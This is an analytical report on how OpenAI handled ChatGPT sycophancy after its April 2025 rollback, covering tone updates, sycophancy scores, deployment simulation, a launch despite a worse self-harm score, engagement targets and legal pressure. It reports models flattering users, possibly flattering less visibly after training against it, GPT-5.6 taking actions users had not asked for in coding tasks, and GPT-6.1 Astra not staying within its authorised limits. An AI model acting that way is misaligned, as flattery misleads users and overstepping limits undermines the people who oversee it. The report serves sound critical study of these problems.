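Some of these updates look like corrections of the one before. OpenAI made ChatGPT more conversational in January and more measured 19 days later. It released GPT-5.3 Instant in early March and cut down its teasers 13 days later. The company didn't call either change a fix. But a teaser invites the user to keep chatting, and OpenAI's testers had disliked HH partly for its over-eagerness to keep the conversation going.

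The October update is the closest to a repeat of April. Free users began receiving the GPT-6 Luna model on 8 October, and three weeks later OpenAI shipped a change to reduce its flattery. Tom's Guide gives the example of "Excellent question!" at the start of nearly every answer. This fault was probably much milder than praising someone for stopping their medication. Still, OpenAI had promised to consider personality before each launch, so either its tests missed the habit or the company thought it too minor to delay GPT-6.

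A supporter of iterative deployment could reply that this is an improvement. OpenAI acted on a mild fault within three weeks, whereas in 2025 it left the mildly sycophantic March version in service for months. The reply is fair, but nobody outside the company has shown how much the October change reduced the flattery. OpenAI also left the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged, perhaps because that model already flattered people less.

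The only reversals recorded in the model release notes between May 2025 and August 2026 are those of the o4-mini version and the thinking-time setting. When a model's tone is at fault, OpenAI seems to prefer to release a correction rather than restore an older model. This keeps the newer model's other improvements but leaves users with the fault until the correction is ready.

### Announcements and known limitations

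OpenAI now tells users much more about small updates than it did in April 2025, but the information is scattered. The model release notes, as updated in late August 2026, omit the chat updates of June and August, and the separate ChatGPT release notes omit the change in tone on 29 October. A user who wants to know why ChatGPT sounds different has to check at least two sets of release notes and the company's blog.

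OpenAI seems not to have announced one change when it made it. It cut GPT-5.2's thinking time on 10 January 2026, but the model release notes list the cuts under 4 February, the day OpenAI reversed the accidental one. OpenAI may have told users about the deliberate cuts earlier, but not in those notes.

The company has done less to keep its promise about known limitations. It started well in June 2025, warning that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode could reduce audio quality and occasionally produce sounds resembling adverts, gibberish or background music. Three days later, an entry for o3-pro listed features the model lacked. None of the five tone updates in the 2026 log has a similar warning. OpenAI's announcement of the August update has no section on limitations either, although it links to a document with a more serious warning than anything in the announcement.

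### Scores for sycophancy

OpenAI reported sycophancy scores for GPT-5 when it launched the model in August 2025. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on the launch, quotes them from the system card, the document in which OpenAI describes its safety tests. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and could provoke a bad answer. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. The version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering did better than both.

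GPT-5's score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. OpenAI has also claimed a reduction of more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Since 64% is slightly less than two-thirds, OpenAI's claim probably comes from a different measurement, perhaps of live conversations.

The GPT-4o in this comparison was presumably the March version that the rollback restored. Its score was nearly three times its successor's, which supports the view that the rollback returned users to a model with a weaker form of much the same fault. The quoted results do not include the April update, so they do not show how much weaker the fault was.

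*GPT-5s Are Alive* describes the lower score as good news but raises the same concern as Adler, that training against sycophancy may only make a model's flattery less obvious. It says subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term, but that targeting one bad behaviour probably won't work in the long term. OpenAI's test can't show whether the model flatters less or just less obviously unless its grader detects flattery that users would miss.

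By August 2026, OpenAI was reporting on related problems in more detail than on sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that month's chat update, has sections on mental health and emotional reliance but none on sycophancy. A model could do well on those measures and still praise a bad essay. The company also warns against generally comparing scores from different cards, because it keeps changing its test questions and graders. To show a trend in sycophancy, OpenAI would have to run one unchanged test on every default model since GPT-4o.

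Outside researchers mostly agree that the newer models are better than GPT-4o. Digital Trends reports that researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer, and that Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared how seven current models replied to people describing conflicts at work or in their personal lives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, GPT-5.4 ranked in the middle, and models from xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba had moderate to high sycophancy scores.

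Other language models did the grading in that study, so the ranking may reflect their biases. The study's more useful finding is that personal conflicts drew more validation than conflicts at work. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had given too little attention to people's use of ChatGPT for personal advice.

### Testing on past conversations

OpenAI has since developed a test that could have helped in April 2025, which its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) calls deployment simulation. The company takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, has the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and has an automatic grader look for content that breaks OpenAI's policies. The company then compares the results with a simulation of the old model.

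For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and that disallowed responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the predictions with that model's actual record. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.2.

OpenAI could have used a grader that looks for unearned praise to compare HH with the March version on thousands of ordinary conversations before any user saw HH, without guessing which prompts would bring out the fault. This method weakens Chen's claim that nothing can replace releasing a model and watching how people respond.

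It doesn't refute the claim. The conversations come from earlier releases, so the company still needs people to use its models to get them. Rewriting only the last answer also can't show how talking to the new model for three weeks affects a person. The July card uses the method to count disallowed content, which does not normally include sycophancy.

### A bad score and a launch

OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and the August update is the best available test of that promise. OpenAI had simulated long conversations between each model and a deliberately difficult user, then measured the share of the model's messages that complied with the company's safety policies.

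| Version | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.1% | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

On self-harm, the share of messages that broke the policies tripled, from 3.3% for the June version to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant. It launched the update anyway, noting that experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. It said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

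The decision resembles the one in April 2025. OpenAI launched after a trial on users went well, even though another kind of test had pointed to a problem. OpenAI had promised to block launches over such warnings "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This time the warning was a score, which ought to be harder to overrule than a tester's feeling that something is off, but OpenAI still overruled it.

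OpenAI had better reasons this time. The August trial tested for harmful responses, whereas the trial of HH measured whether users liked the model, so flattery could not have improved the model's results in the same way. Offline evaluations also concentrate on conversations close to the worst case, while measurements from live use show how common a problem is, as OpenAI explained in its GPT-5.1 system card. A model can therefore get worse in rare, difficult conversations without any visible change in the overall rate. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on self-harm than every version before June.

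The absence of visible change is reassuring only if the trial was large enough to reveal one, and OpenAI did not give the trial's size when it cited the result. Suppose the old model breaks the self-harm policy in 1 of every 10,000 answers and the new one in 3. A trial that checks 10,000 answers from each would find about 1 violation from the old model and 3 from the new, a difference that could easily be chance. With a million answers from each, it would find about 100 and 300, a clear difference.

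OpenAI may have reduced the problem since. Digital Trends reports OpenAI's claim that newer models follow safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Those figures may come from a later model or a different test.

The update also shows that OpenAI has become more open. In May 2025, it said it published system cards for "big new launches". It later published an addendum to the GPT-5 card comparing the default model of 15 August 2025 with the update of 3 October, and in August 2026 it released a card on the same day as the update. Anyone can now use OpenAI's own numbers to criticise the decision, which was not possible when HH came out.

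### Thumbs ratings as a reward

It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI did not promise to drop the signal in its post of 2 May 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who investigated HH concluded that the training had put too much weight on conversations users liked. That conclusion suggests reducing the weight, but not necessarily removing the signal.

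The 2026 system cards reveal little more. They list information that users "provide or generate" among the training data, which may or may not include ratings. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant's changes in tone directly reflected user feedback, but that feedback could have been ratings used directly in training or written complaints that staff read before deciding what to change. The April fault is much more likely to recur if OpenAI trained directly on ratings.

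OpenAI uses one kind of user feedback more safely. For its August 2026 update, it measured factual errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong. The flags help choose the test questions, and a separate grader with web access decides whether the new answers are correct. A user who flags a correct answer out of annoyance adds a poor question to the test but does not train the model to agree with them.

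### Code Orange

The incentives that favoured HH remained. In October 2025, six months after the rollback, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees, according to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". The goals in a linked memo included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every day, so this meant adding at least ten million daily users.

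HH had beaten the other candidates on daily return visits, among other measures, so a target for daily users gives staff a reason to prefer models like it.

That same month, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly", and the company planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong described the company's aim as "healthy engagement" and said people's return visits show that ChatGPT is useful.

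OpenAI could pursue a growth target without relaxing its standards for releases, since better answers, new features or lower prices could also attract more daily users. The studies that found GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol safer than older models are some evidence against a complete relapse, although GPT-4o is an easy model to beat. To find out whether Code Orange left users worse off, researchers would have to compare the GPT-5 of early October 2025 with the default models of the following months.

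Users' preference for flattery adds to the pressure. Tom's Guide describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 models, including ChatGPT, sided with people in personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. The flattering answers left the study's 2,400 participants more convinced that they were right.

### Models that OpenAI held back

In 2026, OpenAI twice held back a model because of its behaviour. In July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, it described pausing a model's internal deployment. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Consistent with this report, the ChatGPT release notes listed two smaller models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, by the end of October, while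 OpenAI's most demanding features still ran on the older GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI apparently let a concern about behaviour stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, something it had failed to do with HH. Judging by its name, Astra was also an incremental update. Shelving a finished model is costly, so it is much stronger evidence of caution than a promise.

However, it's doubtful that the April 2025 episode led to either decision. OpenAI had more recent reasons to worry about models that exceed their instructions. In its July 2026 system card, it reported that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for in coding tasks, although it rarely did so. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, but it attributed this and other new precautions to Astra's ability to find and exploit security flaws without human guidance.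 The company could have made all these decisions without the sycophancy episode.

These cases also lack the difficulty of April, when many users liked HH's fault. Few customers want an AI agent that exceeds its authority, so the company's commercial interest probably agrees with its safety tests. A better test of what OpenAI learned would be a chat model that won its A/B test but that the company refused to release because it flattered people. OpenAI may have had such a model without saying so, since companies have little reason to announce updates they decided against.

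### Legal duties

OpenAI made its promises of May 2025 voluntarily. State officials have since put pressure on the company, first with a December 2025 letter from attorneys general about sycophantic outputs and then with the 42-state subpoena of June 2026. On 14 October 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide, she accuses it of concealing features that make ChatGPT unusually sycophantic to keep people, including minors, on the platform for as long as possible. Families and others have also sued, and Digital Trends reports at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, up from five wrongful-death suits in November 2025.

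None of these actions by itself obliges OpenAI to test its next update for sycophancy. A letter is a request, a subpoena is a demand for records, and the lawsuits concern what the company has already done. These actions may still make OpenAI more careful, because a company will struggle to explain to a jury why it skipped a test that is easy to run and checks for a well-known fault.

It is less clear whether any statute requires such a test. That would depend largely on how the law defines a new model and which dangers it covers. A law that required tests only for new models could have missed the April update, which kept the name GPT-4o. So could a law that required tests only for catastrophic dangers, such as help with weapons. To cover an update like April's, a law would have to apply whenever a company changes the behaviour of a widely used model and name sycophancy or psychological harm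 among the things to test for.
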